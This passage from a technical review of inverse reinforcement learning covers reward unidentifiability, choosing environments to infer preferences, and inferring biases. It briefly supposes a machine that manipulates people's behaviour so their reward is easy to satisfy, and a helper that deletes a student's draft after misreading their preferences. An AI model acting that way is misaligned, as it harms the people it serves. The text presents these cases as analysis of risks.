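That leaves the zero point, which Amin and colleagues still describe as "of no real consequence". A simple example seems to contradict them. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can leave and collect 1, which ends the process, or stay and collect 0 at every step, so it leaves. Adding 0.2 to the reward of every step before the end raises the value of leaving to 1.2 and the value of staying forever to 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent now stays.

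The equivalence theorem applies to one agent in a process that never ends. Amin and colleagues' proof uses the fact that, in such a process, the total discounted time an agent spends across all states is the same for every policy. Adding a fixed amount to the reward at each step therefore raises every policy's value equally. In the example, an agent that leaves gets the extra 0.2 for only one step, while an agent that stays gets it for the discounted equivalent of ten steps.

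The theorem applies to the example if we treat "gone" as another state, where the agent remains forever, and shift the reward there as well. An agent that leaves now collects 1.2 at once and 0.2 at every later step, for a total of 3. Staying is still worth 2, so leaving is better by 1, as it was before the shift.

Skalse and colleagues instead fix both the reward and the potential of a terminal state at 0, so a shift that stops when the episode ends is not potential shaping. Potential shaping with a potential of −2 in every other state would add 0.2 for each step the agent stays and 2 for the step on which it leaves. The totals are again 3 for leaving and 2 for staying.

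The example is consistent with the theorem, but it shows a risk in using the canonical form for tasks that can end. The canonical form sets the lowest state reward to 0, so no state has a negative reward. If the designer also assumes that the agent receives no reward after the task ends, the agent never gains by ending it early, unless ending is itself rewarded. Under the true reward, some states may be so bad that the agent would rather end the task, and the canonical form would hide this.

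A learner can look for such states if it can watch the agent choose between stopping and continuing. Suppose the reward after the end is fixed at 0, and the agent can either stay in a state forever or stop at the next step with no reward for stopping. If it stays, the reward in that state is at least 0, and if it stops, the reward is at most 0. The uncertainty about the zero point then becomes experimental, because the zero point affects behavior the learner can observe.

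## Choosing environments to remove ambiguity, from 2016 onward

Letting an agent choose between stopping and continuing is one example of choosing an environment for the information it provides. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set any transition rules on a fixed set of states can remove the experimental ambiguity to any desired precision with only a few experiments. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter sees its full policy in each environment.

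### Pricing states with gambles

The experimenter first uses a knockout tournament to find the best state. In each match between two states, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the opposing state. If the agent stays, its current state is worth at least as much as the opposing one, whatever the discount factor. The matches do not interfere with each other, so one environment can hold a whole round. With 100 states, the first experiment settles 50 matches, and seven experiments are enough to find the best state. A second tournament, in which the less valuable state advances, finds the worst.

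In the world with three places, the tournaments show that x is best and z is worst. To find out what y is worth, the experimenter makes it impossible to leave x or z and lets the agent at y either stay there for good or take a gamble that leads to x with probability p and to z otherwise. With γ = 0.9, staying at y is worth 4, as before. An agent that gambles collects 0.4 now and has a chance p of collecting 9 later, for an expected total of 0.4 + 9p. The two options are equally good at p = 0.4, which is the reward at y on a scale where z is 0 and x is 1. Other discount factors give the same answer.

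The experimenter doesn't know this number in advance and finds it by repeated halving. At p = 0.5 the agent gambles, so y is worth at most 0.5. At p = 0.25 it stays, so y is worth at least 0.25. It stays again at 0.375 and gambles at 0.4375. After seven experiments, the experimenter knows that y is worth between 0.398 and 0.406. If there are more states, each can have its own gamble with its own odds in the same environment, so finding the values of 98 states takes no more experiments than finding the value of one.

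For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the total is about 21 experiments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. Doubling the number of states adds two experiments, and halving the permitted error adds one. The number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The two tournaments can also run together. The losers of the first round must include a worst state, so the same experiments can compare the losers with each other and the winners with each other, which reduces the total to 14.

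These figures count environments, and in each one the experimenter has to see what the agent would do from many different states. If the experimenter sees only trajectories, every comparison needs a trajectory with its own starting point. The two tournaments take 99 matches each and the gambles take seven choices at each of 98 states, so 21 environments would require 884 trajectories. The agent's mistakes can also cause lasting errors in the estimate. If the agent stays at y by mistake when p is 0.5, the experimenter will then search only above 0.5 and end up with an estimate close to 0.5, however well the agent chooses afterwards.

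Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that a learner could influence an agent's environment so freely. For instance, someone who can only move the walls of a maze can't offer these gambles.

### Pricing goals with obstacles

Walls can still reveal how much someone values a goal. If they climb a low wall to reach it but turn back from a higher one, the goal is worth the first climb to them but not the second. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether babies reason this way. They showed 80 ten-month-olds animations in which a character approached two others. To reach one, it jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one, and to reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The character reached both equally often, so counting its visits would not reveal a preference.

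The two targets then stood at equal distances on flat ground, and the character went to one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. In the barrier experiment, 24 infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. They apparently expected the character to choose the target for which it had been willing to jump higher.

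Jumps over higher barriers are also longer and faster, so the infants might have been responding to distance or speed. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ramps of different slopes, and then with gaps of different widths, which involved no difference in height. The result was the same each time, and the looking times averaged 27.0 and 21.6 seconds across all three experiments. A model in which infants assume that agents maximise reward minus cost accounted for these results and several earlier ones, while simpler models that used only costs, only rewards or particular visual cues did not.

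The looking times show that infants rank the two goals, but not whether they judge how much more one is worth. Even to rank them, an infant has to assume that a higher barrier takes the character more effort to jump, whichever target is behind it. If the character had met only low barriers, it would have jumped them all, and the infants would have had no reason to expect it to choose one target over the other. The experimenters knew which barriers would be informative because they had decided what the character wanted. A learner that doesn't know what the character wants has to work out which obstacles to try.

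### Greedy selection from a limited set

For a learner with a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the feasible set. If some rewards are more plausible than others beforehand, the learner can use the set's total prior probability instead. Before each experiment, the learner calculates how much volume each possible response by the agent would rule out in each available environment. It scores each environment by the smallest of these amounts, because it can't count on a more informative response, and then runs the environment with the highest score.

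In the world with three places, the possible rewards fill a cube, and a third of it remains after the agent goes to x. Suppose the learner can now choose between three environments.

- If it runs the original environment again, the agent may simply go to x again, which would rule out nothing.
- It can offer the agent at y an even gamble between x and z. This rules out at least a quarter of the remaining volume.
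- It can close the paths to x, so that the agent has to choose between y and z. Either choice rules out half of what remains.

The learner therefore closes the paths to x and finds that the agent prefers y to z. The even gamble is then the best experiment because it splits the remaining rewards into two equal sets.

The method relies on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A given observation never rules out more volume late in the series than it would earlier, since previous observations may already have ruled out some of the rewards it contradicts. For example, if an agent turned down the even gamble before the learner closed the paths to x, that would rule out a quarter of the whole cube, but only a twelfth if it happened afterwards.

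It follows that if the best possible strategy can be sure of ruling out a volume F with n experiments, each greedy choice closes at least 1/n of the gap between F and the volume ruled out so far. After n ln(F/ε) experiments, the gap is at most ε. If the whole set of possible rewards has a volume of 1, the greedy learner can get within 0.01 of F using at most about 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy.

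The guarantee is weaker than it looks when there are many states, because volume is then a poor measure of what the learner knows. With 100 states, narrowing the range of each state's reward by only 5 per cent shrinks the feasible set to 0.6 per cent of its original volume. To pin down every reward to within 0.01, the learner would have to set ε to roughly the volume of a 100-dimensional cube with sides of 0.01, which is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The factor of 4.6 then becomes about 460.

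Amin and Singh also tried the method on simulated agents in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. In each simulation, one random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner could build walls and then saw the agent's full policy. Calculating the best maze exactly was impractical, so in each round the greedy learner drew 10 random mazes and used 1,000 rewards sampled from the feasible set to estimate which maze would rule out the most rewards. Two other learners picked mazes at random, ignoring earlier results, and one of them used the same distribution as the greedy learner's candidates. After each round, all three picked a single reward function with an extended version of Ng and Russell's rule. The error was the largest mistake in any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

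With only one maze, the error was above 5, even for the best of 100 mazes and after trying several penalties in the selection rule. After 25 mazes, the better of the two random learners had an error of 0.97 and the greedy learner had an error of 0.27. The greedy learner reached 0.97 after only 16 mazes. An error of 0.27 is small enough for a learner to reliably tell a square worth 1 from a worthless one, but an error of 0.97 is not.

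The selection rule partly explains these low errors. Its penalty favours rewards of zero, and 94 of the 100 squares had a true reward of zero. All three learners used the same rule, so it doesn't explain why the greedy one did better. But the errors might be larger for an agent with small nonzero rewards on every square.

### Tasks that someone else chooses

In the repeated version of the problem, where a person maximises the sum of their own reward and a known task reward, a learner does not need gambles. Amin and colleagues use one fixed environment in which the person can either stay in the current state or leave permanently for a reference state, whose reward they set to zero. The learner offers a task reward for staying and adjusts it by binary search, separately for each state. If the person's own rewards lie between −1 and 1, eight tasks are enough to narrow each of them to an interval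 shorter than 0.01, no matter how many states there are. The task rewards already provide a unit, so no tournament is necessary.

A machine that works for someone usually can't pick its tasks. If it got the same one every day, it would never learn the rest of the person's reward, but it wouldn't have to, because it could copy what the person did the first time. Amin and colleagues therefore ask how often such a learner will make mistakes. For each new task, the learner proposes a policy. If this policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, measured by the person's total reward, this counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates what the learner should have done.

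To keep the number of surprises down, the learner maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is certain to contain the true reward, and always acts as if the reward at its centre were correct. When it surprises the person, it finds out that the demonstrated policy is better than its own under the true reward. Under the reward at the centre, its own policy was at least as good. The true reward must therefore lie on one particular side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. Each surprise shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), and the ellipsoid cannot shrink forever, because all rewards sufficiently close to the true one always stay inside. The number of surprises is therefore at most

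2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

where d is one less than the number of states. With three places and ε = 0.01, this allows 76 surprises. With 100 states it allows about 164,000, which is hard to call reassuring. Amin and colleagues also prove that some dependence on d is unavoidable. Against any learner, an adversary who chooses the tasks can force a number of surprises that grows in proportion to d log(1/ε).

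If the person can only show single trajectories, they should start where the learner made its mistake, because a trajectory from the usual start might never come near it. The learner must then average over many mistakes before it can safely cut the ellipsoid, and the bound grows by a factor of about 1/ε².

So a learner can leave the reward partly unknown and still make only a limited number of mistakes. Amin and colleagues show that if the learner's estimate is off by more than ε, some task that hasn't come up yet could still surprise the person. The bound limits how often such surprises happen, but not when they happen or how bad they are. A household robot could work for years without a mistake and then make a serious one on the first day it has to look after a child.

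### Looking for environments where the estimate would fail

A learner that can pick its environments doesn't have to wait for surprises. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have it look for the environment where acting on its current beliefs would cost the most. The learner has a probability distribution over reward functions R. In an environment T, the expected loss from following a policy π is

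E[V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T)],

where V* is the value of the best policy for R and V^π is the value of π. The learner works out the smallest expected loss it could achieve in each environment, and asks for a demonstration where this is largest.

Suppose the learner in the three-place world knows that x is worth 1, and considers it equally likely that y is worth 0.4 and z nothing, or the reverse. With all paths open, it can't go wrong by walking to x, so it has no use for a demonstration there. If the paths to x are closed and it starts at y, it has to guess whether to stay or move to z. A wrong guess loses 3.6, so its expected loss is 1.8 whichever it chooses. This is therefore the environment in which it should watch the agent.

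The greedy method would also close the paths to x, but the two methods have different aims. A learner that reduces volume tries to determine the values of y and z whenever an available environment can reveal them, while a learner that reduces expected loss does so only if the values could affect what it should do. The second learner can stop once its expected loss is zero in every available environment, because acting on the average of its remaining reward functions will then be optimal in all those environments. It also never uses a demonstration on a maze with no exit, since all policies do equally well there.

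In one experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner place obstacles in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. When it watched the same maze throughout, it found only the nearest goal, because the simulated expert had no reason to go further. With random mazes, it also missed some goals, and in some of those mazes the expert couldn't reach any goal.

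They also tested the idea on a larger maze with continuous movement and on three simulated bodies whose physical properties and gravity they varied. The learner could choose from 20 environments and saw 50 demonstrations in total. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned reward in 10 environments without demonstrations. The table gives these policies' scores, with standard errors, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100. The last column is for behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly.

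| Task | Reward learned from chosen environments | Reward learned from random environments | Reward learned from one environment | Actions copied directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | −6 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 ± 1 |

Learning from several environments usually helped, but the benefit of choosing them carefully is less clear. Randomly chosen environments did slightly better for two of the bodies, and where carefully chosen ones did better, the lead was at most about one and a half standard errors. The Swimmer was unusual because the copied actions worked in every environment, so there was little to gain from knowing the reward. In the maze, more demonstrations from the same environment made no significant difference, as expected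 if the ambiguity was experimental.

This work gave no bound on the number of demonstrations a learner needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives one for a noisily optimal expert whose temperature the learner knows. How much a demonstration reveals depends on how strongly the expert's policy in that environment responds to changes in the reward, which the learner can't calculate without a rough idea of the reward. The learner therefore starts by taking the available environments in turn. Once it has a usable estimate, it chooses the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

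After n rounds, the learner's loss in the worst of the available environments is at most of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some loss may always remain, because that environment may depend on a feature of the reward that none of the others reveal. To learn a reward that transferred equally well, Villin and colleagues needed up to five times fewer demonstrations in their experiments than the methods they compared against, including the 2022 method. If the learner has the wrong temperature, the guarantees still hold with an additional error.

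Other researchers choose environments to learn from different evidence or about different things. In *CRED* (2026), a robot picks the environment in which it will ask someone to compare two trajectories. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) selects the environment expected to most reduce uncertainty about hidden features of how an agent makes decisions.

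### When the learner is part of the environment

In the work described so far, the learner arranges the environment but does not act in it. Rangers who want to understand poachers do act in the environment, and poachers respond to their patrols. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, model such situations as games between a leader, who commits to a policy, and a follower, who sees it and responds. The leader wants to know the follower's reward so that it can choose a better policy.

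Suppose the rangers guard the northern half of a park on half of all days. One poacher gains 4 by going north when it is unguarded and loses 2 when it is guarded. Another knows how to hide and gains 1 in the north either way. Both get nothing in the south. Under the current patrols, each gains 1 on average by going north, so they go north equally often, even if they choose with some randomness. The rangers couldn't tell from years of records which kind of poacher they face. But if they guarded the north every day, the first poacher would mostly go south and the second would mostly keep going north.

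This is experimental unidentifiability, and the rangers can remove it by changing their own policy. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, whichever single policy the leader sticks to, no method of learning from the follower's responses can guarantee a loss below a certain fixed amount with a probability of more than one half, even with unlimited data. Some ambiguity remains however the leader changes its policy. If a poacher got a bonus of 5 whenever the rangers guarded the north, regardless of where the poacher went, the bonus would never affect the poacher's choices. The follower's reward can therefore include a different hidden constant for each of the leader's actions, but the leader can ignore these constants when it plans.

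To learn the rest, the leader tries a range of policies, then repeatedly selects the one whose response should be most informative about the follower's reward. Its eventual loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K responses, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. This is slower than the 1/n rate of Villin and colleagues, whose learner pursues the same reward as the expert. For such a learner, halving a small error in the reward estimate cuts the loss to about a quarter. When the leader's reward differs from the follower's, its loss may be directly proportional to the error.

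In simulations of an anti-poaching problem, choosing patrols in this way did about as well as, or better than, every alternative that Bergerault and colleagues tried. The theory requires the leader to know how random the follower is, and the initial phase can be very long if the follower is nearly optimal, because such a follower rarely takes any action but the best one. The follower must also respond honestly to each policy. A poacher who realised that the rangers were experimenting might stay away from the north for a month to mislead them. Even with an honest follower, the guarantee covers only the rangers' final patrols, not the losses to poachers while the rangers are still learning.

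## When the agent's way of choosing is unknown or misdescribed, 2018 to 2025

Every method for choosing environments assumes that the learner knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. A small example shows what can happen when the learner is wrong about this. In each of three environments, an agent makes one permanent choice between two places. It picks x over y in the first, y over z in the second, and z over x in the third.

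If the agent is optimal, x is worth at least as much as y, y at least as much as z, and z at least as much as x. All three can hold only if the places are worth the same, so only constant rewards are feasible. Judged by volume, the experiments did very well, since the first choice leaves half of the cube of possible rewards, the second leaves a sixth, and the third leaves a line with no volume. But the constant rewards were feasible before the agent did anything, and the learner still doesn't know which place the agent prefers, though it now has a reason to doubt that the agent is optimal.

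The learner can check for indifference by adding a known bonus of 0.01 for choosing y in the first environment. An indifferent agent would then choose y. If the agent still chooses x, no assignment of rewards to places fits all of its choices, so the feasible set is empty.

Allowing for noise doesn't help much. If the learner repeats the three choices many times and the agent chooses the same way as before nine times out of ten in each, the rewards that best fit a noisily optimal agent are again equal. They predict an even split in every environment, so the learner would be treating a steady pattern as chance. The agent may be comparing places on whichever feature stands out, or it may be mistaken about where one of the paths leads. The learner needs to know how the agent chooses before it can infer the agent's values.

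### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann call the agent's way of choosing a planner. A planner p is a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy π, and it contains all of the agent's skill, errors and biases. The agent is a pair (p, R), and the learner sees only the output, π = p(R). To separate this problem from the problem of limited data, they assume the learner already knows the policy perfectly.

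Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. So without an assumption about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

They also give three specific pairs that fit any policy. Take the agent in the three-place world that walks to x and stays there.

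- The agent is greedy, meaning that it takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward is 1 for the action it actually takes in each place and 0 for any other. It has no interest in x as such and simply likes doing what it does.
- The agent takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and its reward is −1 for what it does and 0 for anything else. It dislikes every step it takes and is as bad as possible at avoiding them.
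- The agent has a reward of 0 everywhere, and its planner turns any reward at all into walking to x.

Whether new environments would expose these pairs depends on what counts as a new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann let the policy cover every situation the agent could face, so one can treat the layout of the paths as part of the state. The greedy agent's reward can then be higher for one action before two paths are swapped and for another afterwards, so the pair fits every layout. One could instead assume that what the agent wants doesn't change with the layout, and require the same reward for each place and action throughout. That rules out the first two pairs, because an agent that walks to x under both layouts has to change its action when the paths are swapped, while a greedy agent with a fixed reward would keep taking the same action.

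This objection does not rule out the indifferent agent, whose reward is zero in every layout and whose planner returns whatever the agent does there. It also does not rule out an agent whose reward is the true one with its sign flipped. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of a reward and then applies p. Flipping the sign twice changes nothing, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, in every environment. For example, an agent that values x, y and z at 1, 0.4 and 0 and pursues them well behaves exactly like one that values them at −1, −0.4 and 0 and pursues them as badly as it can.

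Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises once the agent may be suboptimal, and consider it worse than the two that Amin and Singh described. It is as permanent as the ambiguity about units, since it may survive every rearrangement of the environment. But someone who gets the unit wrong still knows which place to take the agent to, while someone who gets the sign wrong will take it to the worst one. The 2016 theorems are unaffected, because they cover only what a learner can find out about an agent it knows to be optimal, not how it could know this.

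### How badly a cautious helper could do

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that a learner that has to act for a person can't find a safe policy that does tolerably well under every reward. The regret of a policy is the loss from following it instead of the best one. For every policy, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

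The argument needs only one reward and its opposite. Suppose a helper starts at y, the discount factor is 0.9, and each place is worth between −1 and 1. If x, y and z are worth 1, 0 and −1, the best plan is to go to x and stay there, for a total of 9, and the worst is to go to z and stay there, for −9. Under the opposite reward, going to x earns −9 and going to z earns 9. A plan that earns v under the first reward earns −v under the second, so its two regrets are 9 − v and 9 + v. These add up to 18, the largest regret possible from y, so at least one of them must be 9 or more.

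This is a worst case. A helper that thought the opposite reward a thousand times less likely should go to x. But the theorem shows that the person's behaviour does not justify those odds, so they have to come from another source.

### The simplest explanation

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether preferring simplicity favours the right pair. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

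Suppose a program specifies a sensible pair, one that matches our own judgement of what a person wants and where they go wrong. A slightly longer program can apply the planner to the reward to produce the person's policy, and a few more instructions can turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. "Reward whatever the policy does", for instance, is a short command. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the sensible one, or even than the simplest pair that fits. The same reasoning applies to the reversed pair, which needs only an instruction to flip two signs.

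Even a slightly more complex explanation can be much less likely under the usual simplicity prior, because each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If flipping the signs takes ten bits, the reversed pair starts out about a thousand times less likely, which would be a useful advantage for the true pair. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and two languages can differ by any fixed amount. In a contrived language, the code for the sensible pair could be a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to languages that express the basic operations briefly, and admit that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

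The degenerate pairs are a more serious threat if the sensible pair is much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they present this as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would include such details for every bias and every kind of decision. It would also have to distinguish mistakes from unusual tastes, and people draw that line differently. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people may change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. The right place for the line can't be determined from the policy alone, so a sensible pair contains information that the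 policy lacks.

This seems right for human beings, but it's less clear for simple agents. A few lines of code could describe a robot that plans perfectly and whose goal is to reach x in any maze, while a list of its moves in every maze would be enormous. The shortest description of its policy therefore probably includes its goal. The greedy pair would still be only a few instructions longer than that description, but it would no longer be shorter than the pair made up of the robot's actual planner and goal.

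The difficulty remains under other measures of complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it persists if one also counts the program's running time. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent agent, whose reward is zero, while the greedy agent is favoured if only complex planners are penalised. If the reward and the planner must be equally complex, other contrived pairs could still divide the complexity evenly.

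### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because such assumptions specify which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They propose building a few of them into the learner.

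One example is a game of poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and Alice is rational under both.

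Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how Alice reached her decision. If a program estimates the odds from the cards and calls when Alice is likely to win, it seems to be after the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when she is likely to lose, it seems to be after Bob. This only works if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest, and a human brain has no labels. They point out that one could watch a real person in another situation, such as a hand where she knows Bob's cards. This new environment would settle the matter for most observers, but they would be assuming that Alice tries to get what she wants, which is false under the reversed pair.

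The choice of assumption matters even more when the learner can influence the person. If a machine shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product, the purchase could mean that they wanted it or that the advertisement overrode what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine which gives even a small probability to the first explanation may gain by changing people's behaviour to suit a reward that is easy to satisfy.

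### Biases of a known form

A learner can infer preferences much better if it knows what kinds of mistakes to expect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, considered people who may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly they discount. If k = 1 and each step is a day, such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

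Varied environments can expose this bias. Suppose someone values a doughnut shop at 6 and a vegetarian café at 10, but divides each value by one plus the number of steps away it is. At a corner one step from the shop and three from the café, the shop is worth 6/2 = 3 and the café 10/4 = 2.5, so they prefer the shop. Ten steps earlier, the shop is worth 6/12 = 0.5 and the café 10/14, or about 0.71, so they prefer the café. If they don't foresee this change, they will set out for the café and end up in the doughnut shop.

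No one with a constant discount factor would do this, because moving both places ten steps further away multiplies both values by the same amount. A learner that assumes a constant factor can explain the two choices only if the person was exactly indifferent both times. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 can infer that the shop is worth between 0.5 and 0.86 times as much as the café. Even if k is unknown, the choice made from far away shows that the café is worth more.

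Evans and colleagues built a learner of this type, which started with a spread of possible rewards, beliefs, biases and noise levels and updated them all together. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop in two episodes and to the café in the third, when it took a long detour that avoided passing the shop. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and attributed the detour to noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent thought it preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This near-even split supports the learner only in that many people also did not assume that the agent preferred the place it visited most often.

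Single episodes could be explained in more ways. When Evans and colleagues showed one route without saying what the agent knew, people cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation to explain it. For example, the agent might not have known about a closer doughnut shop, or might have been heading for a noodle shop that had closed.

A biased agent's rewards can also be easier to infer than a rational agent's. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe an agent near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so a learner cannot tell from its choice which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so a learner that knows the agent is an optimist can identify it.

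### Separating beliefs from preferences

An agent's false beliefs can mislead a learner that uses gambles to infer how much the agent values each state. Suppose an agent in the three-place world values y at 0.4, on the scale where x is 1 and z is 0, but thinks that every gamble succeeds only 0.6 times as often as it really does. Given a choice between staying at y and taking a gamble that leads to x or z, it will gamble only if the real chance of x is at least 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A learner that assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate will conclude that y is worth 0.67, and more experiments of this kind will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

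The error shows up in a different kind of environment, where the agent chooses between two gambles. One leads to y half of the time, the other leads to x with an adjustable chance, and both end at z otherwise. Pessimism affects both gambles equally, so the agent switches to the second when the chance of x reaches 0.2. This implies a value of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for y. The learner now has two values for y, and if it knows that pessimism works as a constant factor, it can recover both the factor and the correct value.

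Without that knowledge, the learner can't tell which value to trust. An agent with accurate beliefs would make the same choices if it valued y at 0.4 as the outcome of a gamble but attached extra value to having it for certain. As with the cycle of three choices, a new environment shows that the learner's assumption is wrong, but the learner needs a further assumption to determine what should replace it.

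Econometricians face this problem whenever they study decisions about the future. Rawat and Rust describe the aim as recovering the discount factor, the reward and the beliefs about what each action leads to from people's choices. The standard method looks for the combination of the three that makes the recorded choices most likely. Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption makes beliefs observable, but it rules out pessimists.

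### Learning the planner from examples

Researchers will never have a complete list of human biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that tested only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine designed to help could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

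Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so that many tasks give evidence about one planner. This isn't enough, because a person who maximises one set of rewards behaves the same as one who minimises the opposite set. They therefore tested two additional assumptions. The first is that the true rewards are known for some of the tasks. The learner is given those rewards, works out the planner from them, and uses it to infer the rewards in the remaining tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal, in which case the learner is given no rewards. It starts with a planner trained to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the observed behaviour.

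The planner was a neural network whose structure resembles the standard calculation of an optimal policy. Shah and colleagues tested it on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 mazes with nonzero rewards in seven squares. The learner received 8,000 policies, and the first method also gave it the rewards behind 7,000 of them. There were 12 kinds of agent: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would lead, and a noisy version of each. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

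| Simulated agent | Network trained to plan optimally | Network trained to plan with noise | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned by starting near optimal | Exact calculation, little or no noise assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Hyperbolic, no foresight | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Noisily optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
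| Noisy and hyperbolic, no foresight | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Among the neural networks, learning the planner scored higher on average than either fixed assumption. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lowered scores more than learning the bias raised them. For the hyperbolic discounter, an exact calculation that left out the bias scored 96.1, while the best network, which could learn the bias, scored 91.1. Shah and colleagues conclude that better networks would be necessary to make the approach practical. However, the exact calculation failed badly for most of the noisy agents because its assumption about noise was wrong.

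A version of the second method that didn't start from an optimal planner scored 2.6, so its inferred rewards were practically worthless. Yet it was the best method at predicting what the agents would do in new mazes with the same rewards and different walls. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for the other networks. The exact calculation, which scored 98.1 for recovering this agent's reward, predicted only 26 per cent. (Several actions are often equally good in these mazes, which lowers all of the figures.) The planner and the reward were each wrong, but together they reproduced the behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. Accurate predictions in rearranged mazes are therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right reward, unless something also constrains the planner.

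These agents were all simulated, and their biases came from a short list. Real people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. If so, there would be no single planner to learn.

### Models that are nearly right

Most applications rely on one of the standard behavioural models being close enough, though it will not be exactly right. Skalse and Abate remark that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Other researchers have measured differences between human data and data generated by the standard models.

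Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors a model can tolerate. Let f be the learner's behavioural model and g the agent's actual way of choosing, both of them functions from rewards to policies. The agent has the true reward R and follows the policy g(R). The learner looks for a reward R′ that would produce this policy according to its own model, so that f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to the error g if every such R′ is equivalent to R. (The definition also requires that f gives equivalent rewards when it is correct, and that g never produces a policy that f considers impossible.)

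They use two standards of equivalence between rewards. The weaker standard requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies in the given environment. The stronger one requires them to produce the same ranking of all policies.

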